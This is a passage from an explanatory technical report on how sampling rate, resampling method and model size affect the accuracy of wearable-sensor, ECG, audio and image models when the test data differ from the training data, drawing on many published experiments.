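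Villa and Casilari also tested their best network on real falls, a much stronger shift. It detected 18 of 22 falls by older adults and 48 of 49 by people with multiple sclerosis. But they ran these tests only at 20 Hz, the rate that had done best on the staged falls, so we can't tell whether a 100 Hz network would have missed more.

### Heartbeats from another database

The most direct test of whether the sampling rate matters when the data source changes is an older study of heart recordings. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and the QRS complex is the sharp spike it shows at each beat. Habib, Karmakar and Yearwood (2020), in *Choosing a Sampling Frequency for ECG QRS Detection Using Convolutional Networks*, trained four kinds of convolutional network to find these spikes in 0.3-second segments. They took three public databases with different patients and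 recording conditions, and converted each to six rates from 50 to 2,000 Hz. They trained each network on one database and tested it on the other two at the same rate.

Accuracy on the unfamiliar databases was lowest at 50 Hz. It improved only marginally above 100 Hz, or in some cases above 250 Hz. The table shows how the median over the six pairs of databases changed with the rate.

| Network | Parameters at 100 Hz | Parameters at 2,000 Hz | Accuracy on other databases |
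|---|---|---|---|
| Classical convolutional | 1,432 | 23,952 | Levels off at 250 Hz |
| Fully convolutional | 2,310 | 34,566 | Peaks at 100 and 500 Hz, rises slightly again from 1,000 Hz |
| Discriminative filter bank | 89,832 | 994,238 | Highest at 100 Hz |
| DenseNet | 177,874 | 47,105,218 | Highest at 100 Hz, close to that at 500 and 1,000 Hz, lower at 2,000 Hz |

These differences are small, with the median changing by less than two points between rates even for the network that varied most. The choice of databases mattered far more. For the classical network at 50 Hz, accuracy ranged from 82.4% to 93.0% depending on which databases were used for training and testing. The median was 90.0%, compared with 92.8% on new patients from the training database.

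DenseNet, in which each layer receives the output of all earlier layers, is the only case that fits the idea of Khaked and colleagues. At the highest sampling rates, it kept improving on new patients from its own database but got worse on the other databases, so its drop in performance between databases grew. However, the original recordings had rates of only 250 to 360 Hz, and Habib and colleagues produced the higher rates by interpolation, which adds no information about the heart. They also made every filter cover 44 milliseconds, so a filter grew from 5 readings at 100 Hz to 89 at 2,000 Hz, and DenseNet as a whole became 265 times larger. The network's size could therefore explain the larger drop just as well as the sampling rate could.

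Size alone doesn't explain the results either. Habib and colleagues concluded that the two largest networks, DenseNet and the filter-bank network, generalised better than the two small ones. Among the sampling rates that the original recordings can support (50, 100 and 250 Hz), the lowest gave the worst results and the other two showed no consistent difference.

Newer and larger ECG studies mostly test on patients from the same source as the training data. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) compared 100 and 500 Hz on PTB-XL, a collection of about 22,000 recordings. The filters were five times as long at 500 Hz, so each covered the same amount of time at both rates. Models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. At the higher rate, one residual network fell from 0.930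 to 0.922 and an Inception network rose from 0.921 to 0.931, both within the margin of error.

The clearest change in that comparison was in a small network that used hand-crafted features. Its AUC fell from 0.874 at 100 Hz to 0.852 at 500 Hz. The features came from wavelets, which split a signal into frequency bands that depend on the sampling rate, so the same formulas describe different parts of the heartbeat at the two rates. Hand-crafted features are therefore still sensitive to the sampling rate, and they may need more adjustment than a network that learns its own filters.

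An average over many diagnoses can also hide effects that cancel out. Salimi, Kalmady and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Best Practices for ECG Pre-Processing in Machine Learning*, trained three models on three datasets at five rates from 50 to 500 Hz, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Across all experiments, the correlation between rate and F1 was 0.008, practically zero. Yet the rate had a statistically significant effect on 10 of the 20 heart conditions so, as with the stairs, whether it matters depends on what the model has to recognise. The deep networks recognised atrial fibrillation best at higher rates, while one network recognised normal rhythm best at 50 Hz.

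### More readings without more information

Two ECG experiments nearly separate the effect of a longer input from the effect of faster signal components, although neither was designed to.

In *ECGXtract*, Abuzied, Abd-Eltawab and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks to measure features of the heartbeat, such as the length of the QRS complex, from signals sampled at 100 or 500 Hz. They first removed frequencies outside 0.5 to 40 Hz. The remaining frequencies were below the Nyquist limit at both rates, so the two versions contained essentially the same information, although the 500 Hz version had five times as many readings. The networks were about equally accurate at both rates on the eight features tested, but training took 17 minutes at 500 Hz, compared with 9 at 100 Hz.

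In the other experiment, extra readings helped. Ansari, Qaraqe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing ECG-based heart age*, trained two networks to estimate a patient's age from PTB-XL recordings. They created the 200, 300 and 400 Hz versions by interpolating the 100 Hz recordings, which added no new information. Even so, the larger network's mean squared error dropped from 148.4 at 100 Hz to 108.8 at 200 Hz and 103.4 at 300 Hz, or typical errors of about 12.2, 10.4 and 10.2 years. The network had 6.94 million parameters at 100 Hz and 6.98 million at 300 Hz, so its size doesn't explain the improvement.

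How the network fitted the signal did change. Its filters cover 17 readings, which is 170 milliseconds at 100 Hz but 85 at 200 Hz. The network also shortens the signal at each stage, so a longer input leaves more data at the last stage. Above 300 Hz the error rose again, which Ansari and colleagues attribute to an output layer that has to handle longer and longer input. An effect like this is easy to mistake for an effect of the sampling rate itself, when the cause is that the network suits one input length better than another.

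Both experiments used a single source of data. They show that a longer input does not necessarily lower the in-distribution score, but not how it affects the drop in score under input shift.

### Image resolution

There is one large experiment on this question for images, but none for wearables. Raising an image's resolution while showing the same scene is like raising the sampling rate while keeping the window the same length. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trained networks at several resolutions on about 153,000 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection and tested them on two other collections, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. Going from 224 × 224 to 512 × 512 pixels, about five times as many pixels, raised the AUC on the outside data by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The gain appeared on both outside collections and with every network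 and set of starting weights tested.

This is good evidence against a general rule that finer input makes a model do worse on outside data. It is weaker evidence about the drop in score from the model's own data source to outside data, because a network that gains a point on outside data may gain as much or more on data from its own source. But for someone choosing a resolution for use in other hospitals, the score on outside data is what matters.

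X-rays may also differ from wrist movements in an important way. Small details in an X-ray can be the disease itself, while the fast part of a wrist recording probably contains much less that a network can use. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) compared image sizes from 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and the largest was best on average and for 11 of 14 findings. It cites an earlier experiment by Sabottke and Spieler that had found the best results between 256 and 448 pixels a side.

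Medical teams often choose the resolution before they look at outside data. *Development and multicenter external validation of a deep learning model*, a study of a spinal ligament disease, compared resolutions at one hospital, found no further gain above 448 × 448 pixels, and used that size for the later validation. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but it can't show whether another resolution would have been more robust. The same limitation applies to the fall detector that Villa and Casilari tested only at 20 Hz.

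### An experiment that would settle the question

Suppose 100 people wear the same model of watch on both wrists, and both watches record at 100 Hz. Researchers train on the left wrist and measure the fall by testing on a left-out person's left and right wrists. From the same recordings they prepare three versions of every two-second window:

| Version | Readings per window | Frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|
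| Full | 200 | Up to 50 Hz |
| Smoothed | 200 | Up to 10 Hz |
| Reduced | 50 | Up to 10 Hz |

The smoothed version is the full version after a low-pass filter. The reduced version keeps only every fourth reading of the smoothed version, which makes it a 25 Hz recording without aliasing.

The full and smoothed versions can go into the same network, with the same parameters, computation and time span per filter, so if performance falls more with the full version, fast signal components are responsible. The smoothed and reduced versions contain the same information, so a larger fall with the smoothed version would point to its longer input. If performance falls equally with all three, neither fast components nor input length explains the HARVAR results, and the difference between the two wristband brands becomes the most likely cause.

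Comparing the smoothed and reduced versions is harder, because the network can't stay the same in every respect. A filter of five readings covers 200 milliseconds at 25 Hz but only 50 milliseconds at 100 Hz. Lengthening it to 20 readings restores the time span but gives it four times as many weights. A compromise is to keep five weights and space them four readings apart, which covers 170 milliseconds. It would be best to run the comparison with both ordinary and spaced filters to see whether the result changes.

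The number of people matters as much as the design. For each person, researchers would subtract the fall at one rate from the fall at the other. If $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across people and $d$ is the smallest average difference worth finding, the number of people needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With $s = 0.15$ and $d = 0.05$ in F1 (the first is a guess, but the wearers in HARVAR varied a lot), this gives about 71 people. With HARVAR's 16 participants, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would be about 0.1. Researchers should also train each network several times with different random seeds, and repeat the test with a tilted watch and another brand, reduced to the same rate in both training and testing.

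Existing experiments each have some of these elements:

| Study | Change tested at every rate | Low-pass filter | What else changed with the rate | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicer and colleagues | Younger to older wearers | None described | Network settings | 22 for training, 18 for testing |
| *Effects of Sampling Frequency on Human Activity Recognition with Machine Learning* | New wearer | No | Nothing in the classifier's input size | 30 |
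| Nguyen and Han | None stated | Yes | Input length, time span per filter | 9 |
| Villa and Casilari, fixed design | New wearer | Yes | Input length, time span per filter | 10 |
| Habib and colleagues | Another database | None described | Input length, parameters | 205 recordings |
| Abuzied and colleagues | None beyond new recordings | Yes | Input length | About 18,900 |

The experiments by Bicer and colleagues and by Habib and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because both applied a real shift at every sampling rate. Both used public data, so adding a filter and a fixed network to either experiment would take little work. Even with those additions, neither would show what happens when the sensor moves or its brand changes, because that requires simultaneous recordings from several devices.

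Finding enough participants should be possible. *Sampling Frequency Requirements for Estimating Physical Activity Metrics from Wearable Accelerometer Data* combined data from 321 people across 11 datasets and derived every sampling rate from the same underlying signal. It measured summaries of physical activity and did not train networks to recognise activities, and most participants were young and healthy. But the datasets include phones, watches and research devices worn on different parts of the body, so a team could train networks on some datasets and test them on the others at each rate.

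## What goes wrong when training and test data have different sampling rates?

The experiments in the last chapter used the same sampling rate to train and test each model. In everyday use, a recogniser often receives data at a rate that was absent from its training data. *HALO* (2026), which presents an activity recogniser for many kinds of motion sensor, uses datasets recorded at 20 to 100 Hz, so a four-second window can hold from 80 to 400 readings.

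A network can fail at a new sampling rate without having overfitted. What it learned about walking may be sound, but either converting the data between rates altered the signal or the data was never converted.

### Converting between 64 and 100 Hz

Khaked and colleagues used linear interpolation to upsample each window of 64 Hz wristband data to 100 Hz, the rate their networks were trained on. This couldn't restore the frequencies between 32 and 50 Hz, which were missing from the wristband data.

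The straight lines also distort what the watch did record. Suppose the wrist vibrates at 20 Hz. The watch takes about three readings per cycle, and lines drawn between them cut off the peaks. To calculate the loss, picture a triangle standing on each reading, as tall as the reading and falling to zero at its two neighbours. The triangles add up to exactly the joined-up line. Smearing a rectangle one reading-interval wide with a second, identical rectangle gives this triangle. A single rectangle passes a frequency $f$ with strength $\sin(\pi f/f_s)/(\pi f/f_s)$, known as the sinc function, and smearing twice multiplies the two strengths:

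$$H(f) = \left(\frac{\sin(\pi f/f_s)}{\pi f/f_s}\right)^2$$

With $f = 20$ and $f_s = 64$, this is (0.831/0.982)², or about 0.72. The vibration keeps 72% of its size.

The lines also add a vibration that the wrist never made. At 64 readings per second, a 20 Hz wave and a 44 Hz wave can give identical readings, because 44 = 64 − 20. The jagged line contains both waves, each scaled by the value of $H$ at its frequency. At 44 Hz, $H$ is (0.831/2.160)², or about 0.15, so the stretched window has a 44 Hz vibration about 15% as large as the original one.

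The same formula works in the other direction, with $f_s = 100$. Without a low-pass filter, content at 32–50 Hz folds down to 14–32 Hz. For each vibration, the table shows the two largest components after conversion, as a share of the vibration's original size. It assumes that the 64 Hz watch filtered out the 40 Hz vibration before recording.

| True vibration | After 64 to 100 Hz | After 100 to 64 Hz, no filter |
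|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 2 Hz at almost 100% | 2 Hz at almost 100% |
| 10 Hz | 10 Hz at 92%, 46 Hz at 3% | 10 Hz at 97%, 26 Hz at 1% |
| 20 Hz | 20 Hz at 72%, 44 Hz at 15% | 20 Hz at 88%, 16 Hz at 5% |
| 40 Hz | Absent | 24 Hz at 57%, 4 Hz at 25% |

The 4 Hz component comes from the straight lines. They turn part of the 40 Hz vibration into 60 Hz, which then folds down to 4 Hz, in the middle of the frequency range of walking.

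Slow movements are almost unaffected, whether the test data has a higher or lower sampling rate than the training data. If most human activity is below 10 Hz, a network that relies on the movement itself should lose little accuracy, but one that relies on fast vibrations could lose a lot.

### When nobody converts the signal

A convolutional filter covers a fixed number of readings, so the time it spans depends on the sampling rate. If someone feeds 64 Hz readings into a network trained at 100 Hz without resampling them, or the file wrongly gives their rate as 100 Hz, every movement looks 100/64 = 1.56 times as fast. Someone walking at 1.8 steps per second appears to take 2.8, which is a normal pace for running. If the rates are reversed, the same walk appears to slow to 1.15 steps per second. Resampling to the right rate removes this error completely, because each filter then spans the same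 amount of time as in training. Khaked and colleagues did resample, so this error can't have contributed to their results.

In *Rotor Localization and Phase Mapping of Cardiac Excitation Waves*, Lebert, Ravi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify which stage of its cycle each point in the heart was in, using a few snapshots of simulated electrical waves. Its accuracy dropped when the time interval between snapshots was different in training and testing. When they hid random parts of the training images, the network was 99% accurate at the training interval of five time steps and 96 to 97% accurate at three or seven steps. The hidden patches had nothing to do with timing, so even unrelated variety in the training data can make a network less sensitive to the sampling rate.

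Image networks had a similar problem. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the Train-Test Resolution Discrepancy*, noticed that the usual training method cuts random pieces out of photographs and enlarges them, so objects tend to look bigger in training than in testing. Testing at a somewhat higher resolution than in training made objects look about the same size as they had in training and raised accuracy. A network trained on 128 × 128 images reached 77.1% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark after they retrained only its last layers at the test resolution. Images with the same number of pixels can differ in how much of an object each pixel covers, much as two windows of 128 readings can last different lengths of time. Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Patch n' Pack*, later trained a single network on images of many resolutions and shapes, and it worked well over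 a wide range of them.

If a window holds a fixed number of readings, it also covers more time as the sampling rate drops. *STELLA* (2026), which connects motion sensors to a language model, compared these windows with windows of a fixed duration at lower rates. On the MHEALTH dataset, accuracy fell by less than 0.35 points at 25 Hz when the duration was fixed. When the number of readings was fixed, a window at 6.25 Hz lasted 32 seconds and often included several activities, and F1 dropped to 85%. On a second dataset, however, going from 100 to 50 Hz with a fixed number of readings raised accuracy by 3.4 points, because each window captured more of the activity.

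### Tests at an unfamiliar rate

Hand-crafted features can make a recogniser almost insensitive to the sampling rate. In *A Study on Hyperparameters Configurations for an Efficient Human Activity Recognition System*, Ferreira, Mendes-Moreira and Cardoso (2023) trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on means, standard deviations and correlations. They trained it at each of six rates from 1 to 100 Hz and tested each version at all six, using windows of equal duration. For six of the eight people tested, the best result came from training and testing at different rates. Since 30 of the 36 possible pairs of rates are mismatched, chance would produce about this result if a mismatch did no harm.

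For one person, a classifier trained at 100 Hz reached 91.1% when tested at 100 Hz, 91.4% at 25 Hz and 82.0% at 1 Hz. These are the best results from many settings, chosen separately at each test rate, so they overstate performance at all three. An average over five seconds is nearly the same whether it comes from 500 readings or 125, which probably explains why the result barely changed between 100 Hz and 25 Hz.

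Neural networks can also handle a wide range of sampling rates if they are trained on several. In *Smartphone Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition Robust to Different Sampling Rates*, Hasegawa (2020) trained a convolutional network on data from 100 people, 20 at each of five rates, and tested it on data from 50 others. Linear interpolation gave every window the same length.

| Test rate | In training? | Network's accuracy | With added low-rate copies and adversarial training |
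|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | Yes | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| 33.3 Hz | No | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| 12.5 Hz | Yes | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| 10 Hz | No | 83.9% | 86.3% |
| 6.25 Hz | Yes | 74.7% | 82.5% |
| 4 Hz | No | 39.2% | 46.0% |

Accuracy did not visibly drop at a rate that was absent from training but lay between training rates. It collapsed at the lowest rates, where the data start to lose the movement. A network using hand-crafted features scored 70.5% at 100 Hz and 45.3% at 4 Hz, a smaller drop than the unmodified convolutional network's, which left it more accurate at 4 Hz.

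*Impact of reduced sampling rate on accelerometer-based physical activity monitoring*, by Small, Khalid and colleagues, uses a single accelerometer model, which avoids the mix of brands that complicates HARVAR. Healthy adults wore two of the devices side by side, one recording at 25 Hz and the other at 100 Hz. Measured activity was 3.1 to 13.9% lower at 25 Hz, although the two sets of results correlated at 0.97 or more. Machine-learning models also classified more time as sedentary and less as sleep and light activity in the 25 Hz data.

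The gap was wider when the researchers resampled by linear interpolation than when they copied the nearest reading. The formula for $H$ may explain why. At 25 Hz, linear interpolation keeps 88% of a 5 Hz movement and 57% of a 10 Hz one. Copying the nearest reading has the response of a single rectangle, which isn't squared, so it keeps 94% and 76%. But copying also creates larger false vibrations, which add to the total acceleration, so its closer agreement with the 100 Hz device doesn't prove that it reproduced the movement better.

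### Networks that miss the high frequencies

Some networks lose accuracy even after a careful conversion. *IKrNet* (Fall, Granese and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to tell from an ECG whether a volunteer had taken sotalol, a drug that changes the heart's rhythm. Recordings made at 500 Hz were reduced to lower rates and then stretched back to 500 Hz with smooth curves, so the filters always covered the same amount of time. The table shows accuracy in percent at four of the eight rates, on clean recordings that cardiologists had picked by hand.

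| Network | Rates in training | 500 Hz | 250 Hz | 180 Hz | 150 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 500 Hz only | 95.8 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 86.1 |
| DenseNet | Three, including 180 Hz | 95.9 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 90.3 |
| IKrNet | 500 Hz only | 96.7 | 96.6 | 94.9 | 93.4 |
| IKrNet | Three, including 180 Hz | 96.6 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.1 |

Halving the rate lowered DenseNet's score by less than a point, but going down to 150 Hz lowered it by almost ten. Most of the errors at 150 Hz were false positives. The network still identified 98.6% of the recordings made after the drug, but its precision dropped from 96% to 81% because it also detected the drug in many people who hadn't taken it. Perhaps the smoothing caused by a lower rate makes a normal heartbeat look like one recorded after the drug.

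On unselected everyday recordings, the same DenseNet's score fell from 79.7% to 63.0% when the test sampling rate was lowered from 500 to 150 Hz. A DenseNet trained on such recordings, also only at 500 Hz, fell from 90.0% to 87.4%. It had about ten times as many training examples, and noisier ones, so we can't tell whether quantity or variety made the difference. But the comparison shows that the harm from a rate mismatch depends heavily on what a network learned to use.

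An experiment with music shows most directly that missing high frequencies can cause the damage. *Dissecting Performance Degradation in Audio Source Separation under Sampling Frequency Mismatch* (Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tested networks trained on 44.1 kHz music to split songs into vocals, bass, drums and other sounds. The researchers gave them 8 kHz songs properly resampled to 44.1 kHz, which left the band above 4 kHz empty. They then repeated the test with a little random noise in the resampling formula, which filled that band with noise that rose and fell with the music. The scores are for vocals, in decibels, and higher is better.

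| Network | Original 44.1 kHz | From 8 kHz, ordinary resampling | From 8 kHz, noisy resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-TasNet | 5.95 | 0.91 | 5.06 |
| BSRNN | 6.58 | 3.47 | 6.05 |
| HT-Demucs | 8.85 | 7.98 | 8.03 |
| SCNet | 9.46 | 9.33 | 9.32 |
| BS-RoFormer | 10.83 | 10.59 | 10.51 |

Conv-TasNet recovered about four fifths of its lost performance without retraining, even though the noise contained no new information about the song. It apparently needed some content in the upper band, but the exact content mattered much less. Adding noise to the finished signal didn't help, probably because that noise also covered the real music below 4 kHz. The two networks with the lowest original scores fell the most, so here the better networks were also more robust.

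Imamura and colleagues had a small network learn its own resampling formula for BSRNN, and the network copied low frequencies into the empty upper band. Linear interpolation does something similar as a side effect, as with the false 44 Hz vibration. Cleaner resampling would leave the upper band empty, so it might not have helped the 100 Hz networks in HARVAR and could even have made them worse.

### Remedies

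The obvious remedy is to resample everything to one rate with a proper low-pass filter, but this doesn't hide the original rate. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes resampling radio signals this way so that a model can't identify transmitters by the rate of the recording. But after Hasegawa stretched all windows to the same length, a second network could still identify the original rate from the activity network's internal features, with up to 96.9% accuracy on the training data, because stretched low-rate signals are smoother.

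Downsampling all the data to the lowest rate involved is safer. Hasegawa's recogniser did better on 6.25 Hz data when all its training data was reduced to 6.25 Hz than when it was trained on mixed rates. For the two wristbands in HARVAR, this would mean removing frequencies above 32 Hz from the 100 Hz recordings, resampling them to 64 Hz, and training and testing at 64 Hz. The matched-rate experiments suggest that activity recognisers lose little this way, but downsampling would be a worse choice for a task that needs the high frequencies.

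When the test rate is unknown, training at several rates works well. Adding filtered low-rate copies of the training data raised the accuracy of Hasegawa's network at 6.25 Hz from 74.7% to 82.3%. Hasegawa also tried adversarial training, which rewards a network for learning features that don't reveal the sampling rate. On its own, it left accuracy at 6.25 Hz almost unchanged (74.8%), though it helped somewhat when the training data came from few people.

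Artificial copies are not a perfect substitute for real low-rate recordings. Adversarial training without the copies did best on real recordings made at 40 Hz. Hasegawa suspects that filtering and thinning don't quite reproduce what a slower sensor records.

A network can also accept different rates directly. Wi-Fi sensing, which recognises movements from their effect on radio signals, needs this because it gets a reading only when a data packet arrives. In *Practical Wi-Fi-based Motion Recognition Under Variable Traffic Patterns*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 67 packets per second during video streaming, 27 during web browsing and 10 on an idle connection. They built a transformer that takes any number of readings and trained it on data with varying rates and randomly chosen readings. Even without this varied training, the design beat ordinary convolutional and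 recurrent networks. Adding the training made its accuracy much steadier across rates.

Ordinary networks may be enough when the rates are less extreme. *Channel State Information for Human Activity Recognition with Low Sampling Rates* (2023) tested convolutional networks for Wi-Fi sensing with mixed and interpolated rates and reported F1 scores above 0.85 at lower rates.

### How much of the HARVAR result could this explain?

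Only the tests that changed the device involved resampling, so a rate mismatch could have contributed to the fall only in those tests. The fall in them was 0.35 for networks trained at 100 Hz and 0.17 for those trained at 64 Hz. The calculations predict a larger fall for the 100 Hz networks, because stretching leaves an empty band and weakens a 20 Hz vibration more than thinning does. If the change of hardware did equal harm in both directions and thinning did none, the mismatch would account for the difference of 0.18, about half of the larger fall.

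The other experiments suggest that the sampling rate explains a smaller share of the fall. Going from 500 to 250 Hz is a bigger reduction than going from 100 to 64 Hz, and it lowered the more fragile ECG network's score by 0.9 points on clean recordings and 3.7 on everyday ones. The networks trained on Bluesense data also fell by 0.45 when only the wrist changed, so they were fragile for some other reason, which may have hurt them on the new device too. A few hundredths of F1 is a more plausible estimate than half the fall, unless the Bluesense recordings contain strong vibrations between 32 and 50 Hz that differ between walking and making a salad. A frequency plot of the existing recordings would show whether they do.

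## Do larger image and language models fall further under shift?

HARVAR compared three networks on 16 people, too few of either to settle whether larger networks lose more accuracy when the data change. Research on photographs offers much more evidence. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 networks under 213 test conditions, and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models. In most such experiments, larger networks lose about as much accuracy as smaller ones, or less. The exceptions come mainly from medical images, datasets with misleading backgrounds, and recent models that combine images with text.

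### Effective robustness

In the first chapter's example, model A scored 95 on the old watch and 75 on the new one, while model B scored 85 and 72. To find out how far a model with A's starting score normally falls, researchers test many models on both watches and plot each model's new-watch score against its old-watch score.

The points tend to form a straight line if both axes use a logit scale. The logit of an accuracy $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, such as the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors. Miller and colleagues use the probit scale, which comes from the normal distribution and has much the same effect.

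Suppose the new watch halves the odds of a right answer for most models. On a logit scale this gives a line with a slope of 1:

| Score on old watch | Odds | Halved odds | Expected score on new watch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 42.9% | 17.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 66.7% | 13.3 |
| 85% | 5.67 | 2.83 | 73.9% | 11.1 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 90.5% | 4.5 |

Effective robustness is the actual score under shift minus the expected one. Taori and colleagues write it as

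$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the in-distribution score of model $f$, $\text{acc}_2$ is its score under shift, and $\beta$ is the fitted line. Model B has an effective robustness of 72 − 73.9 = −1.9, so it does about as well as expected. Model A has 75 − 90.5 = −15.5, so something is wrong with it beyond the usual effect of the new watch.

Every model in the table has an effective robustness of zero, yet the falls in accuracy range from 4.5 to 17.1 points. On this line, a larger network that is more accurate would fall less and still have an effective robustness of zero. On a line with half the slope, a more accurate model can fall further. For example, if the new odds are the square root of the old ones, a model with 80% accuracy drops to 66.7%, while one with 90% drops to 75%. It is therefore worth checking both whether larger networks fall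 further and whether they lie below the line.

High effective robustness doesn't by itself make a model useful. On a set of video frames, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images scored on average 6.7 points above what their in-distribution accuracy predicted. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the same network without that training. The training had lowered in-distribution accuracy so much that even a poor score under shift was higher than predicted.

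### Photographs, 2019 to 2021

The early experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) altered the ImageNet test images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. They divided each network's rise in error by the rise for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averaged over the 15 alterations. A value of 100% means the network lost as much accuracy as AlexNet.

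ResNet-50 had a value of 105.0. Its error on unaltered images was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, so newer networks had become far more accurate without losing less accuracy when images were altered. But larger versions of the same design lost less. The value fell from 92.8 for DenseNet-121 to 84.6 for DenseNet-161 (the numbers count layers), and from 88.6 for ResNeXt-50 to 80.1 for ResNeXt-101. The larger networks also changed their answers less often across sequences of slightly altered images. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that a larger network has more redundancy, so it can still recognise an object when noise ruins some of its features. That is plausible, but their experiments don't separate redundancy from the other effects of size.

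Taori and colleagues published scores for every network they tested, so we can compare sizes. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 38 kinds of alteration, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in points. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs that researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

| Network | ImageNet | Altered images | Fall | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
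|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.8 | +0.46 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 40.5 | 32.8 | +0.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 34.5 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 46.1 | 31.3 | +0.01 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 47.8 | 30.5 | +0.27 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.5 | 43.8 | 32.7 | −0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.1 | 60.3 | 22.8 | +0.17 |

On altered images, the largest ResNet falls about four points less than the smallest. Part of this difference comes from its higher starting score, but the alterations also cut its odds of a right answer by a factor of 3.9, compared with 4.3 for the smallest. On ImageNetV2, all seven networks are within a point of the line, and their distance from it doesn't rise or fall with their size.

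The EfficientNets are an especially relevant comparison because the larger versions also take higher-resolution images. Their MACs grow for both reasons Khaked and colleagues considered, a bigger network and a finer input. B5 nevertheless falls ten points less than B0 on altered images.

Across networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on altered images barely predicted effective robustness on the newly collected photographs of ImageNetV2, with a correlation of about 0.25. A network that copes with artificial blur may therefore do no better on photographs from a new source. Switching to a new watch is probably more like changing the source of the photographs than blurring them.

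In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and DeepAugment, a way to vary training images. Taori and colleagues report that combining DeepAugment with a similar method, AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, while some networks with extra training data reached up to 29.1. They also tested the combined method at two network sizes on their altered photographs, and the larger network still kept its advantage. A ResNet-50 fell 17.5 points, from 75.8% to 58.3%, and a larger ResNeXt-101 fell 14.3 points, from 79.9% to 65.6%.

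### Size or training data?

The largest networks are often also trained on more data, which can make size look more helpful than it is. Taori and colleagues tested four ResNeXt-101 networks of increasing width, all pretrained on the same billion Instagram images. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.59, 1.51, 1.54 and 1.26 points, from narrowest to widest. All four were clearly above the line, but the wider networks were no further above it than the narrowest.

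Extra data also helped a small network. A ResNet-18 trained with more data had an effective robustness of 1.74, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary one. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23, and five networks of different sizes from another family, also trained with extra data, all had negative effective robustness. Training on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet images lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness. The benefit seems to depend on how the new data differ from the old, but Taori and colleagues couldn't establish which differences help.

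Miller and colleagues then varied model size while holding the training source fixed. They trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction of it. Across 1,060 models, a straight line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy on the probit scale explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy under shift. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the same line. Older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests also fell on that line, so neither simple nor complex models did better under shift than their in-distribution accuracy predicted.

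They found the same pattern for satellite images from later years, where the line explained 98.4% of the variation. The pattern was less regular for wildlife photographs from new cameras, where networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. Someone who compared, on those photographs, a large pretrained network with a small one trained from scratch could easily mistake the effect of pretraining for an effect of size.

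### A newer test with gradual shifts

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to change pictures gradually, for example by adding snow or making them look like cartoons. It tested more than 40 networks on 14 such shifts. Its main measure again compares a network's loss of accuracy with AlexNet's, but on a scale where AlexNet scores 1 and lower is better.

| Family | Values from smallest to largest network |
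|---|---|
| DeiT3 | 0.747, 0.758, 0.610, 0.574, 0.582 |
| ResNet | 0.954, 0.843, 0.945, 0.842, 0.790 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.809, 0.609, 0.686, 0.672 |
| MAE | 0.732, 0.571, 0.542 |
| DINOv2 | 0.639, 0.524, 0.349, 0.431 |

In all five families, the largest network lost less under shift than the smallest. The MAE family was the only one where every increase in size helped, and in three families the largest network wasn't the best. The family also mattered a lot. The smallest DINOv2 network lost less than any of the ResNets.

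Dünkel and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger networks to their higher in-distribution accuracy. When they controlled for that accuracy, the correlation between size and accuracy under shift in the DeiT3 family was −0.358, so larger DeiT3 networks tended to do slightly worse under shift than smaller ones with the same in-distribution accuracy. This is some evidence that size itself makes networks less robust.

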